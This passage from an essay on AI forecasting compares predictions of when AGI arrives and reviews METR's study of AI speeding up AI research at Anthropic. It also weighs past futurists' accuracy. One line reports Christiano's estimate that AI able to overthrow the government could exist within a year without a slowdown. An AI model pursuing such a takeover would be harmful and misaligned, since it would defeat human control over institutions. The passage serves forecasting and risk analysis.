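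Erdil also doubts that intelligence alone transforms an economy. In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu described the Industrial Revolution as more than an increase in horsepower, because farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed together. Both expected very capable AI to be one part of a similarly broad change.

Other forecasters are much more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

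The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow deployment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate processes, and expect adoption to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around electricity, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests, but in use missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

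Their argument is about adoption, which Patel's mostly leaves out, so both could be right. AI might match the best researchers by 2030 while hospitals spend the 2030s working out how to use it. The views conflict only if AI can remove the obstacles to adoption, by redesigning factories, testing its own reliability or founding companies that replace the slow ones. A driverless taxi firm, for example, didn't have to persuade existing taxi firms to change, but it still had to satisfy regulators.

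| Forecaster | Prediction | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | AGI, by the panel's definition | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 2047 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
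| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large economic effects | Over decades |

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Several of these dates depend on whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development. If it has, forecasts that extend past rates of progress will give dates that are too late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

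Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

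METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

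Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of possible bottlenecks. News coverage also made the finding sound broader than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR measured scores on well-specified tasks and was unsure how far they carry over to other work. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

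Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the lab's models, found in October that AI was automating some parts of research with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating research from end to end. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said at the end of November that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

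These statements may not contradict each other, because AI can contribute a great deal to research without making it any faster if the research is also getting harder. Chip research, for example, has become harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can therefore stay steady while the effort behind it grows rapidly, and Google may have needed AI's help just to keep its models improving at the old rate. The two statements also had different purposes, since a safety report has to assess a danger, while the head of a laboratory usually uses an interview to promote its progress.

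Figures on how much researchers use AI don't settle whether it can automate AI research and development. Patel cites OpenAI's report that its heaviest users among researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures measure inputs to research rather than its output. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found early evidence from a test called InnovationEval that AI could not yet automate this work.

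When AGI arrives depends heavily on how large the speed-up is and how long it lasts. Suppose AGI needs another 14 years of progress at the old pace, which would put it in 2040. It would arrive in 2036 at 1.4 times that pace and in 2033 at twice that pace. If the pace is already twice the old one and keeps doubling every year, AGI would arrive in 2029. METR's measurements are compatible with all three speed-ups, because eleven weeks of observation can't establish whether an acceleration will continue.

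Stine's forecast of "near-infinite speeds by 1982" also assumed that each doubling would come sooner than the last. But faster vehicles didn't help engineers design still faster ones, whereas better AI can plausibly help design better AI. The new forecast therefore has a mechanism that Stine's lacked, though something else, such as the supply of chips, could still stop the process early.

### Karnofsky's and Luu's conclusions

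Karnofsky and Luu both studied past futurists to judge current claims about the long-run future, and drew nearly opposite conclusions. Karnofsky thinks the three science-fiction writers did well enough to show that people can say useful things decades ahead. The writers guessed casually, while current AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers, training in calibration, and reports that took thousands of hours. Even if those forecasts are no better than Asimov's, or as bad as Heinlein's, Karnofsky thinks the possibility of transformative AI deserves serious attention.

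Luu looked at how futurists reached their conclusions. Those who extended exponential trends, or applied one big idea to every subject, scored very badly, and people with deep knowledge of a field did much better. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, got about half of his predictions right. Kurzweil expected computing to accelerate when semiconductor engineers already knew that processors were about to get harder to speed up, and undergraduates were learning about the problem in class.

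On this view, care doesn't improve an AI forecast if the method is to extend a curve in the belief that it will continue. But Luu acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which took the futurists from an independent list and the accurate forecasters from Luu's memory. Simon and Newell also knew as much about artificial intelligence as anyone in 1958, yet their forecasts failed, and Wise's study of older predictions found no link between specialist knowledge and accuracy.

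Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Karnofsky is asking whether to prepare, while Luu is asking whether to believe a particular forecast. A 17.5 per cent chance is a good reason not to believe the forecast, but it is still ample reason to prepare for something as important as electricity. Luu's method also suggests testing a forecast by asking the people closest to the work what obstacles they expect soon. Anthropic's redactions make that hard for outsiders, because the details METR could not publish include those about bottlenecks.

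### Evidence that should change the choice of class

A forecaster who has put weights on the three classes can adjust them by checking, for example, whether predicted dates get closer. In 2001 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to become unlimited by 2011, but by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years in 15. Predicted dates for human-level AI moved back in much the same way for half a century. If the panel's median for AGI is still about 24 years away when it next answers, AGI will look more like a receding goal. If the date comes closer by several years at a time, the class of receding goals deserves less weight.

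The panel's ratings have changed only a little so far. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Among all participants who answered both times, 15 per cent raised their rating by more than one point, while 11 per cent lowered it by more than one point.

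The best evidence for a lasting break in the trend would be continued acceleration at companies whose chip supply was growing no faster than before. This evidence would be stronger if several companies reported it and let outsiders publish the data. If progress slowed whenever new data centres were late, AI would resemble industries that depend on construction, and forecasts of power supply would matter more than forecasts of software.

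Completed buildings are a better guide to construction than announcements. Forecasters who counted reactor orders were badly wrong because utilities later cancelled so many of them. A forecaster should therefore track how many gigawatts of data centres are running, how many gigawatts companies have cancelled, and how long approval takes in places that voted against data centres.

Test scores will become less useful for this purpose because the measurement problems that Kinniment and colleagues describe grow as models improve. A high score on another well-defined test would mostly confirm what forecasters already know. They would learn more from seeing AI systems succeed at work where nobody can easily check the result, such as choosing which research problem to pursue, or from seeing employers let AI do such work without supervision.

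Erdil has predicted that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both predictions will be easy to score. Success with the robots would be a reason to expect more from AI in the physical world, where past forecasts were worst. Whether many households would then buy such a robot is a separate question, for which the Picturephone is one relevant comparison.
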